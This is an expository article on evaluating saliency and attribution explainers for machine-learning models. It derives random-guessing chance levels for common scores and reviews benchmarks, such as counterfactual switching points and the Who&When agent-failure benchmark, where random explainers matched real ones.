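# Sanity Checks for Saliency and Attribution Explanations: Random Baselines, Small Benchmarks and Dependence on the Trained Model

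## What explainers produce and how benchmarks score them

Sanity checks for saliency and attribution explanations test the methods that researchers use to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Such a method can score well on a benchmark, meaning a shared set of test problems with a scoring rule, without reflecting anything the model has learned. For example, a benchmark might contain loan applications with five features each, such as income and age, only one of which determined the model's answer. A method that names three features per application and includes the right one 60% of the time does no better than choosing three features at random.

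An explainer is a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns the parts of the input, or of a larger system, that produced the output. The parts it may choose from in one example form the candidate set. In the loan case, the candidate set is five features. In other cases, it might be the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph or the members of a team of AI agents. Many explainers return an attribution, which is an importance score for each part of the input. When the parts are the pixels of an image, the attribution forms a picture called a saliency map.

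*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. For a model F, an input x with n features and a comparison input x′, called the baseline input, an attribution is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the prediction F(x). The baseline input represents the absence of anything for the model to respond to, and for photographs it is often a black image. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that infinitely many attributions fit a single prediction, because the prediction supplies one equation while the attribution has as many unknowns as the input has features. Explainers differ in the extra rule they use to select one attribution.

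### How the common explainers work

Several explainers start from the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes when one input value changes slightly. A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, using multipliers (the weights) set by training. A single backward pass through these layers gives the gradient for every pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made a saliency map by taking the gradient of the score for one class, such as "dog", dropping the signs and keeping the largest value across each pixel's colour channels.

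Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by its input value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher regardless of how much is invested in each. For someone with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of investing one more unit of money, while the product measures the contribution of the money already invested.

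A gradient can also vanish where it should not. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard network component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has flattened out by x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and x gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline input to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

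IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It backpropagates the gradient through the network but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, which gives sharp, detailed pictures. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the feature maps in the last convolutional layer. Each map is a coarse grid (14 by 14 in some networks) that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part. The result is blurry but differs by class. Selvaraju and colleagues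 noted that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same picture for the cat and dog classes when given a photograph containing both animals.

LIME and SHAP can explain a model using only its inputs and outputs, without gradients. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random subsets of the words or image patches, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original. The coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed one at a time. Lundberg and Lee proved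 that LIME's regression yields exactly these values under one particular weighting of the samples, which differs from the weighting LIME uses.

### How benchmarks score them

The most direct way to score an explainer is to compare its output with a known answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on book and DVD reviews, limiting each to at most ten features per review, so they knew which features mattered. Each explainer then named ten features and was scored on the share of the classifier's actual features it found. LIME found more than 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews. They also scored a procedure that picked ten features at random, a baseline that many later benchmarks lack.

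*XAI-Units* (2025) supplies hand-built models, with formulas from which the correct attributions follow. Which attributions count as correct still depends partly on convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley calculation assigns half to each feature, and they regard a preference for either as somewhat subjective. *XAI-Units* calculates its answers relative to a baseline input, usually zero, so an explainer built on another convention can score lower without being wrong about the model.

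Localisation scores compare a saliency map with the position of an object that people have marked in the image. In the pointing game, the map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls on the marked object, and accuracy is the proportion of hits. A stricter variant draws a box around the brightest region and compares it with the human-drawn box. Selvaraju and colleagues report an error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM on this test, against 61.12% for gradient maps on the same network. Simonyan and colleagues entered gradient maps in a 2013 localisation contest and reached 46.4% error with five guesses per image. The winner reached 29.9%, but it had been trained on marked object positions. The Grad-CAM and gradient-map results are respectable for networks trained only on image labels. However, localisation scores measure how well a map finds objects, and a classifier may respond to something else.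 Sundararajan and colleagues show a butterfly on a leaf where the leaf also contributes to the prediction.

Removal-based scores need no human marking. They measure how a model's output changes when the parts an explainer ranked highest are deleted or replaced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the usual forms. The deletion score measures how fast the output falls as pixels are removed in order of importance. The insertion score tracks the output as pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image. For text, comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top-ranked words, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain.

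Deleting pixels produces an image unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network's output may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of damaged inputs, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explainer. One response, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), trains a new model on the damaged data, which takes considerable computation. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explainers by deletion and insertion also depends heavily on what replaces the missing pixels.

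### Faithfulness and plausibility

These scores are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its output tends to be convincing because it imitates human explanations, but it isn't guaranteed to have any connection to the decision it is supposed to explain. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

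Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly enough to settle whether an explanation is faithful, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. The November 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that conclusions about faithfulness vary with the task and the model, and still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Localisation is probably the weakest of the proxies above. Sarpong and Commey observe that a map can match the human-drawn box perfectly while the model relies on features outside the box.

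### Beating a guess and depending on the model

The checks in the following sections test whether an explainer scores better than an uninformed one and whether its explanations depend on the trained model at all. An uninformed explainer never consults the trained model; it may choose at random or follow a fixed rule such as "choose the centre". Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the other, and one well-known experiment shows why.

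Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies. Every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. If it labels a husky in snow as a wolf, Guided Backpropagation may well highlight the dog, because the method partly reconstructs the input image. Wang and colleagues use this case to show how a method can pass a localisation test while missing the reason for the prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same when they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model. An explainer can therefore locate the dog more often than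 a random pixel would, even if its maps don't depend on what the classifier learned.

LIME's explanation of the classifier's mistake on the same husky photograph correctly highlights the snow. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing such explanations and 25 did afterwards, while the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. In the pointing game, with a box around the dog, this explanation counts as a miss because its highest point lies in the snow. A randomly chosen pixel would land inside the box some of the time, so over a set of similar photographs LIME would score below chance, even though its explanations depend on the model and describe it correctly.

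Dependence on the model is still not a sufficient test. An explainer could compute the gradient correctly and then report the features with the smallest values as the most important. Its output would change whenever the weights changed, but it would still be useless. Adebayo and colleagues found that plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps do change when the weights are random, which shows that the maps depend on the weights but not that they are accurate.

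### What "small" means for a benchmark

People call a benchmark small for several largely unrelated reasons. One is that it offers few candidates per example, which makes a lucky guess likely. This matters in Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents, where the explainer is often a language model judge that has to name the agent at fault and the step where the run went wrong. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), on a subset averaging 5.7 agents per run, a GPT-4o judge named the right agent in 59.77% of runs and the right step in 6.90%. Naming the agent is a coarser task, so a judge that picks the wrong step still gets credit if the right agent took it.

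A benchmark may also have few examples, which makes its score unstable but doesn't make a guess more likely to be right. *POIROT* (2026) tests a method for assigning blame within agent teams on 121 Who&When cases, of which 23 have two agents, 89 have three and nine have four. Each case has few candidates, but there are enough cases that one more correct answer raises accuracy by less than a percentage point. The paper's other tests use 10 runs per fault scenario in one environment and 17 per error pattern in another, so a single run shifts the score by ten points in the first and almost six in the second. Adding runs would make those scores more stable, but adding cases to Who&When would not make it harder to guess the right agent out of three.

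Finally, a task may be so simple that almost any choice scores well, however many examples and candidates there are. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but nearly any of them is a hit in the pointing game if the object fills most of the frame. *Worse than Random* (2026) documents a related effect in feature selection, which means choosing a useful subset of features for a whole dataset and involves no explanation. On four of its datasets, including the image collection COIL20, random subsets came close to the maximum accuracy with almost no variation between draws, because any subset was enough for the classifier. Random choice did worst on madelon, a synthetic dataset with a few relevant features among many noisy ones.

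## Calculating what random guessing would score

In the loan example, three random picks from five features include the right one 60% of the time. With 50 features, they include it 6% of the time. These percentages are chance levels. A chance level is the average score of a random explainer on a given benchmark. For most common scores, it can be calculated from the number of candidates n, the number of correct candidates m and the number of picks k.

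### Picks and lists

If m of n candidates are correct, an explainer that picks one at random is right with probability m/n. This is the chance level for top-1 accuracy, which is 20% when one of five candidates is correct and 2% when one of 50 is correct.

For several picks, it is easiest to count the ways of missing. C(n,k) is the number of different sets of k candidates that one can choose from n, and C(n−m,k) is the number of those sets that contain only wrong candidates. The probability of at least one hit is therefore

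1 − C(n−m,k) / C(n,k)

If one of five features is correct, three random picks have a 60% chance of including it, because four of the ten possible sets miss it. With 50 features, the chance falls to 6%, because 18,424 of the 19,600 possible sets miss it. In general, when only one feature is correct, k random picks from n features include it with probability k/n. If two features are correct, the chance of picking at least one is 90% with five features and 12% with 50.

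Precision is the share of the picks that are correct. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, model a random ranking as a draw without replacement, so each place in the ranking holds a correct item with probability m/n. The expected precision is then m/n for any number of picks. In the loan example, the three picks include the right feature 60% of the time. When they do, one pick in three is correct, so precision averages 20%. Recall is the share of the correct candidates that the explainer finds. Random guessing scores k/n on average, and an explainer that names everything scores 100%. *ADABOOK & MULTIBOOK* (2020) makes the same point about classifiers, and adds that guessing yields 90% precision when 90% of the cases are positive.

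The same calculation applies to images in the pointing game, where n is the number of pixels and m is the number that fall on the object, so the chance level is the fraction of the image that the object covers.

Researchers also compare two explainers by counting the features that both place in their top k and dividing by k. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lists this score as feature agreement. Treating the first list as the correct set makes m equal to k, so two random lists share k/n of their entries on average. For two random top-3 lists, that is 43% with seven features and 75% in a four-word sentence, where the lists can't agree on less than 67%. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that agreement between explainers of text models generally rises as k approaches the number of tokens (words or pieces of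 words) in the sentence. Chance accounts for at least part of that rise, because k/n rises too. A stricter variant counts a feature only if both lists give it the same rank, which lowers the chance level to 1/n, or 14% for seven features.

An overlap score is easier to interpret than most similarity measures because its chance level is known. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) compared maps from a medical-image classifier before and after randomising its weights. The overlap of the maps' top 10% of image patches was 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10, even though their cosine similarity of 0.963 looks like near-perfect agreement.

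Ties complicate all of these counts. Grad-CAM and other explainers that keep only positive values can give many candidates a score of exactly zero, and the order among them is arbitrary. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) gives the expected number of hits when there are ties: for each tied group, multiply the share of correct candidates in the group by the number of top-k places the group fills, then add the results. Suppose an explainer gives one loan feature a score of 1 and the other four a score of 0, and the correct feature is among the four. The tied group fills two of the top three places, so the explainer gets a hit half the time. Software that breaks ties by position in the list can give a very different answer. If the correct feature always comes first in the data, such software will give a score of 100% to an explainer that scores every feature the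 same.

### Candidate sets of different sizes and repeated tries

Candidate sets often vary in size between examples. Suppose three examples have 2, 2 and 20 candidates, with one correct candidate each. Random guessing would score 50%, 50% and 5% on them, which averages to 35%. Dividing one by the average set size of eight instead gives 12.5%. An explainer that scored 30% would then seem to do more than twice as well as guessing, when it actually does worse.

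Dividing 1 by the average set size underestimates the chance score when set sizes vary, because small sets raise the average of 1/n by more than large sets lower it. The result is therefore only a lower bound. For example, one subset of Who&When averages 5.7 agents per run, so random guessing would name the agent at fault at least 17.5% of the time.

Some benchmarks require several answers per item. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, multiplies the guessing probabilities of the fields in each item. The probability is 1/2 for a yes/no field, 1/N for a choice among N options, and zero for free text or a number. An item with one yes/no field and one four-option field therefore has a chance level of 12.5%. The same multiplication applies to an explainer that has to name both the agent at fault and the type of error, provided that the two answers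 are independent.

Repeated tries push the chance level up. If an evaluation runs an explainer r times on the same example and counts a success when any run is right, a random explainer with probability p per run fails every time with probability (1−p)^r. The chance level becomes

1 − (1−p)^r

With p = 0.2, the chance of picking the right feature at least once in five tries is 67%. For the loan applications, with three picks per try, it is 99%, and with 50 features instead of five it falls to 27%. The formula assumes the tries are independent. If features can't be repeated across tries, each try just adds more picks, and five different picks from five features always include the right one.

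The same inflation can occur less visibly when an evaluation runs five explainers and keeps the best answer for each example. This amounts to five tries per example, although explainers that tend to agree raise the score less than independent guesses would. Keeping only the explainer with the best total score also inflates the result, but by less as the number of examples grows.

### Many candidates and few correct ones

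Explainers for graph neural networks select parts of a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Usually only a few edges matter. If 6 of 100 edges are important and the benchmark scores the share of edges classified correctly, an explainer that selects nothing gets 94%. Selecting six edges at random scores only 89% on average, because most of them are unimportant and each of those adds an error. The uninformed baseline should therefore be 94%, the higher of the two scores. *Zorro* (2021) describes this problem in a synthetic benchmark with five correct nodes among about 100, and reports precision alongside accuracy for that reason.

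The chance level depends on how a paper defines "accuracy". *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) criticizes papers in this field for using the word with "wildly differing definitions". One definition is the share of edges in the explanation that are correct. For six picks from the 100 edges, random guessing would score 6% under that definition, but 89% if accuracy means the share of all edges classified correctly.

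AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not reward an explainer for selecting nothing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average for any n and m, and an explainer that gives every edge the same score also gets 0.5.

When correct candidates are rare, AUROC can be high even if the top-ranked candidates are all wrong. Suppose an explainer ranks 100 edges, six of which are correct, and puts six wrong edges first and the correct ones in places 7 to 12. Each correct edge ranks above 88 of the 94 wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.94.

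Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) encountered a milder form of this problem in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. They trained a model to find circuits, the small sets of internal connections that are sufficient for a network to produce a particular behaviour. On 16 test cases, the median AUROC was 0.946, and the median correct circuit contained 5.7% of the edges. When they allowed their method no more edges than the correct circuit had, median precision was 0.534 and median recall was 0.462, both far above the chance level of about 0.06. However, two older methods with slightly lower AUROC had higher precision and recall. Removing one component of the new method lowered precision by 0.15 but AUROC by only 0.02.

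Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. It is calculated by taking the precision at each correct candidate in the list and averaging the results. The explainer that placed the six correct edges in places 7 to 12 gets 0.35. Judging that score requires the chance level, which many researchers take to be m/n. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that this is only an approximation, and a poor one for short lists. He listed all ten ways of placing two correct documents among five and found that average precision has a mean of 0.593, while m/n is 0.40. The gap falls below 0.01 once the list has about 600 items, far more than the number of features, words or agents in a typical explanation.

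The case of one correct candidate shows where the gap comes from. Average precision is then one divided by the candidate's rank, and every rank is equally likely. For five candidates the mean is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 46%, because the lucky first place counts for so much. Manzhos and colleagues proved a general formula. For a complete ranking it becomes

(1/n) × [ n(m−1)/(n−1) + Hₙ(n−m)/(n−1) ]

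where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 6 correct edges among 100 it gives 0.10, so the score of 0.35 is well above chance even though the six highest-ranked edges are wrong. Benchmarks that report the area under a precision-recall curve need a further adjustment. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives separate chance levels for different ways of joining the points of the curve.

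| Score | Chance level | 1 correct of 5 | 1 correct of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | m/n | 20% | 2% |
| At least one hit in three picks | 1 − C(n−m,k)/C(n,k) | 60% | 6% |
| Precision of three picks | m/n | 20% | 2% |
| Recall of three picks | k/n | 60% | 6% |
| Overlap of two top-3 lists | k/n | 60% | 6% |
| Average precision | formula above | 46% | 9% |
| AUROC | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

AUROC is undefined when the correct set is empty, as Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) point out in *B-XAIC Dataset*. One of their tasks is to detect boron in a molecule, and almost 98% of the molecules contain none, so no atom in them deserves more credit than another. They score such cases separately, giving 1 if no atom's importance is an outlier and 0 otherwise. An explainer that gives every atom the same score would get 1 on this part and 0.5 on the AUROC part. Its average of 0.75 would beat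 11 of the 14 explainers they tested on atoms. Proszewska and colleagues use the average only as a summary and warn that it can hide a weak result on one part.

### The chance-corrected score

Raw scores from benchmarks with different chance levels are hard to compare. The chance-corrected score rescales them so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect explainer gets 1:

(score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

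If an explainer finds the right answer in a share q of the examples and guesses in the rest, its raw score is q + (1−q)c, where c is the chance level. Solving for q gives the formula. If three picks include the right feature 70% of the time, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.60)/0.40 = 0.25 with five candidates and (0.70 − 0.06)/0.94 = 0.68 with 50. A negative value means the explainer did worse than guessing.

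Question-answering benchmarks use this correction to put different formats on one scale. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, includes questions that ask models to put four items in the correct order. A random order puts one item in the right place on average, so the chance level is 25%, the same as for a four-option question. For numerical answers, the benchmark sets the margin of error so that guessing also averages 25%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) corrects rates of agreement between a model's answers and its later judgements of them, because the raw rates depend on the format of each test as well as the model's behaviour.

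Work on explanations has been slower to correct for chance. According to *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), the correction is not standard in medical imaging, where papers either report the overlap between a map and a marked region without a baseline or compare it with the region's share of the area. Feature selection has had a corrected overlap score for much longer. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed an index for two lists of k features, chosen from n, that share r. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) writes it as (rn − k²)/(k(n − k)), which is the overlap r/k corrected for its chance level k/n. Two top-3 lists from seven features that share two entries have a raw overlap of 67% and an index of 0.42.

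When a score cannot reach 1, the highest possible score should replace the 1 in the formula's denominator. For example, if only one feature is correct and the explainer picks three, precision is at most 33%. Leaving the 1 in the denominator would give a perfect explainer a score of (0.33 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.17.

The score also depends on whether the correction for guessing comes before or after averaging. *MuseBench* (2026), whose questions about audiovisual art have varying numbers of options, corrects each question separately and then averages. A right answer always counts as 1, while a wrong answer counts as −1 with two options and about −0.05 with twenty. In the earlier case of three examples with 2, 2 and 20 candidates, an explainer that is right on both small sets and wrong on the large one gets 0.65. One that is right on the large set and only one small set gets 0.33, although its task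 was harder. Averaging first and then correcting gives both explainers 0.49. Random guessing averages zero with either method, so both are valid, but their results are not interchangeable.

The correction does not make two benchmarks equally difficult. In a 50-word review, 45 of the words might be "the", "of" and other implausible answers. An explainer that rules these out without using the model, then picks three of the remaining five at random, will include the right word 60% of the time. The formula would still subtract only 6%. Conversely, five candidates that the model treats almost identically may be harder to tell apart than 50 distinct ones.

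When the correct answers are not spread evenly, the score for guessing also depends on how the guesses are made. Picking uniformly at random from five candidates scores 20% wherever the correct answers lie. But if the first candidate is correct in 70% of the examples, always naming it scores 70%, which is 0.63 after the chance correction. Guessing in proportion to how often each candidate is correct would score 51% if the other four share the remainder equally. The benchmark therefore has at least three defensible figures for "chance". *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) describes a long-running disagreement among statisticians over which to use. It also notes that a correction with the same value for every method leaves their ranking unchanged. The chance-corrected score therefore helps to compare results across benchmarks and to show whether an explainer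 beats guessing, but it can't change which explainer comes first on a single benchmark.

### When to simulate

The formulas assume that the score depends only on which candidates the explainer picked. Removal-based scores also depend on how the model responds when features are removed. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, look for the smallest set of features whose removal changes the model's prediction. In their running example, a model predicts a user's gender from the films the user has watched, and two of their methods remove films in order of importance until the prediction flips. Suppose a user has watched 11 films and three of them matter. If removing any one of the three flips the prediction, a random order needs three removals on average. If all three must be removed, it needs nine on average. Since n and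 m are the same in both cases, no formula based only on them can give the chance level, so one has to run random rankings through the model and count the removals needed.

Angelakis measured the random baseline for the deletion and insertion scores using 1,200 random attributions on one type of classifier. Random attribution averaged 0.376 on both scores. That average could not have been predicted from the number of image patches, and it holds only for those models and images.

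Simulation is also safer when the explainer must return a connected region or subgraph, because the candidates are then no longer equally likely to be picked. For example, pixels near the centre of an image belong to more possible regions than pixels at the edge. The random explainer should obey the same restriction and use the same scoring code as the real one, with the same number of picks, the same number of tries and the same rule for ties.

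*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide to evaluating explainers in climate science, draws a random value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. When a score calls the explainer again, for example to test how the map responds to a small change in the input, the guide draws a new random map. In tests that randomise the model, it keeps the random map fixed, because a high score requires the map to change and a new draw would pass without any connection to the model. A simulation like this is easy to check on a case with a known answer. For example, picking three of five candidates at random, when only one is correct, should score 60% on average.

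## Benchmarks where random explainers did as well as real ones

Ramon and colleagues compared a random explainer with three real ones on 13 datasets. The random explainer tied with the real ones on the datasets where each example has few features to choose from. Ten of the datasets record behaviour, such as the films a person has watched, and three contain text. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear and a nonlinear classifier, then searched for small sets of features whose removal flips a prediction. They removed a feature by setting it to zero, as if the person had never watched the film.

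Trying every combination of features to find which removals flip a prediction takes too long. For one user who had watched 34 films, a complete search took almost two hours to find that six films had to be removed. Ramon and colleagues therefore compared three faster methods. SEDC first removes each feature on its own. If no single removal flips the prediction, it keeps the one that moved the model's score furthest towards the other class, tries removing each remaining feature along with it, and continues from the best set so far. LIME-C and SHAP-C remove features in the order given by a LIME or SHAP attribution.

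The score is the switching point, the number of features removed by the time the prediction flips. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Only active features, meaning those that aren't already zero, can be removed, so they form the candidate set. On the linear models, the three methods had the same median on every dataset:

| Dataset | Features in the dataset | Active features per example (mean) | Median switching point, all three methods | Median switching point, random |
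|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 190,991 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ecommerce | 21,880 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Twitter | 4,569 | 9.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fraud | 107,345 | 11.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 20news | 41,356 | 68.0 | 2 | 11 |
| Movielens_100k | 1,682 | 68.7 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Libimseti | 166,353 | 229.2 | 3 | 29 |

Flickr has more features than any other dataset, but its average example has only two active ones. Ramon and colleagues explain the tie by noting that a random explainer has to pick the active feature when an example has only one, and has a 50% chance of picking the right one when there are two and one of them flips the prediction. On Flickr, random removal needed only one feature to flip the prediction in at least three quarters of the examples. No explainer can need fewer, so even a perfect method would have tied with random on those examples.

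Small candidate sets also hide differences between the real methods. On the nonlinear models, all three had a median of 1 on the five datasets with the fewest active features. On Libimseti, the medians were 2 for SEDC, 4.2 for LIME-C and 5 for SHAP-C, compared with 19 for the random baseline.

The number of active features doesn't fully determine how well a random explainer does. Examples in 20news and Movielens_100k have about the same number of active features, but a random explainer had to remove twice as many on 20news. Presumably fewer of the words in a 20news post affect the prediction.

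### How the comparison was set up

Fraud looks out of place in the table because its examples have more active features than those in Twitter, where random did slightly worse than the real methods. It is there because Ramon and colleagues compared switching points only on examples that every method had explained. SHAP-C failed on Fraud examples with more than 12 active features, where all its importance scores were zero, so the comparison excluded the examples on which random guessing would probably have done worst. It kept 82% of the examples for the linear model and 75% for the nonlinear one. Increasing SHAP-C's sample size from 5,000 to 7,000 fixed the problem, but the published comparison uses 5,000.

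The tie on the nonlinear Flickr model is also based on only about 85 of the 300 examples, because each method found an explanation for fewer than 29% of them.

The random explainer in this study also uses the model's score. It removes randomly chosen features one at a time, keeping each removal only if the score moves towards the other class. A purely random order would include features that have no effect, so it would usually need more removals. The gaps on 20news and Libimseti would probably be larger against such an order, and some of the ties might become narrow wins for the real methods.

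### Tables with few columns

The same problem can arise with tabular data, such as loan records. *OpenXAI* (2022), a framework for evaluating explainers, used tabular datasets in its first release that it describes as simple and low-dimensional. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that OpenXAI treats the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear classifier, as the correct explanation for every row of a dataset.

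Luck is harder to detect when the correct answer is the same for every row. Suppose the score is the overlap between an explainer's top three features and the correct top three, out of seven. The chance level is then 43%, and a random explainer that draws a new list for each row will score very close to 43% over thousands of rows. But an explainer that gives every row the same random list makes only one guess for the whole dataset. Of the 35 possible lists, 13 share at least two features with the correct one, so this explainer has a 37% chance of scoring 67% or more, however many rows there are.

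Explainers sometimes return the same list for every row. On COMPAS, the OpenXAI dataset with the fewest features, *Rule of Thumb* found that LIME and gradients gave the same importance scores regardless of the feature values. Both explainers use the model, so their agreement with its coefficients is probably not luck. However, agreement on many rows is no stronger evidence of that than agreement on one, because every row repeats the same comparison.

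### Explanations by training example

Some explainers point to a training example instead of a part of the input. If a model labels a photograph "cat", the explainer returns the training image it ranks as most relevant to that prediction. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed the identical class test for such explainers in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. An explainer passes if the training example it returns belongs to the class the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues consider this a minimal requirement, since people are unlikely to trust a "cat" prediction explained by a picture of a dog.

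In the experiments with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the explainer chose from 5,000 training images, about 500 of which belonged to the right class, so a random choice passes 10% of the time. With K classes of equal size, the chance level is 1/K, and adding training examples doesn't lower it.

One of the tested explainers uses influence functions, which estimate how much worse the model would do on the test input if it had been trained without a given example. With small neural networks, this explainer passed 10% of the time on CIFAR10, 9% on the ten handwritten digits of MNIST and 24% on AGNews, which has four classes of news articles. All three rates are close to chance. Grad-Cos, which compares the gradients of the test input and the training example by their angle, passed at least 99% of the time on the same networks.

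The influence functions scored at chance because a few training examples had extremely large gradients, and the method returned those examples for test inputs of any class. An explainer that always returns the same training example passes 1/K of the time, just as a random one does. Hanawa and colleagues tried to repair the method by cancelling out the size of the gradients. This raised the pass rate from 9% to 82% on MNIST, but only from 10% to 12% on CIFAR10.

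The summary table averages over datasets with four to ten classes and has no row for random choice. Influence functions average 37%, and the Fisher kernel, another gradient-based method, averages 23%. If all classes were the same size, guessing would average about 17% over the same experiments. The chance-corrected scores would then be about 0.25 for influence functions and 0.07 for the Fisher kernel, so the Fisher kernel does only slightly better than guessing.

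*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) lists the expected score of a random explainer next to its results. On the identical class test, which measures whether a method returns training examples of the right class, influence functions scored at chance on MNIST (0.107 against 0.100) but reached 0.835 on CIFAR-10. The paper suggests that the final layer of its MNIST model had too few parameters for influence functions to work well. Yet on the same model they scored 0.991 on a test of how early a ranking finds deliberately mislabelled training examples, where random ranking scores 0.5. A method that compares gradients scored 0.979 on the identical class test but only 0.030 on the mislabelling test. The chance-level result therefore shows that influence functions were bad at returning examples of the right class on this model, but not that their rankings were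 useless.

Beating 10% on MNIST is also easy. Hanawa and colleagues found that returning the training image with the most similar pixels, which doesn't use the model, passed 93% of the time.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

The same question arises with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of AI agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 184 runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team for the task, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps. Three experts labelled each run with the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed, and with the agent that took that step.

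Zhang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o as a judge in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table shows accuracy in percent, first when the judge was given the correct answer to the team's task and then when it was not.

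| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-crafted team | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-crafted team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.10 | 12.00 | 19.06 | 4.16 |
| All-at-once | 54.33 / 51.12 | 55.17 / 53.44 | 12.50 / 13.53 | 5.26 / 3.51 |
| Step-by-step | 35.20 / 26.02 | 34.48 / 32.75 | 25.51 / 15.31 | 7.02 / 8.77 |
| Binary search | 44.13 / 30.11 | 51.72 / 36.21 | 23.98 / 16.59 | 6.90 / 6.90 |

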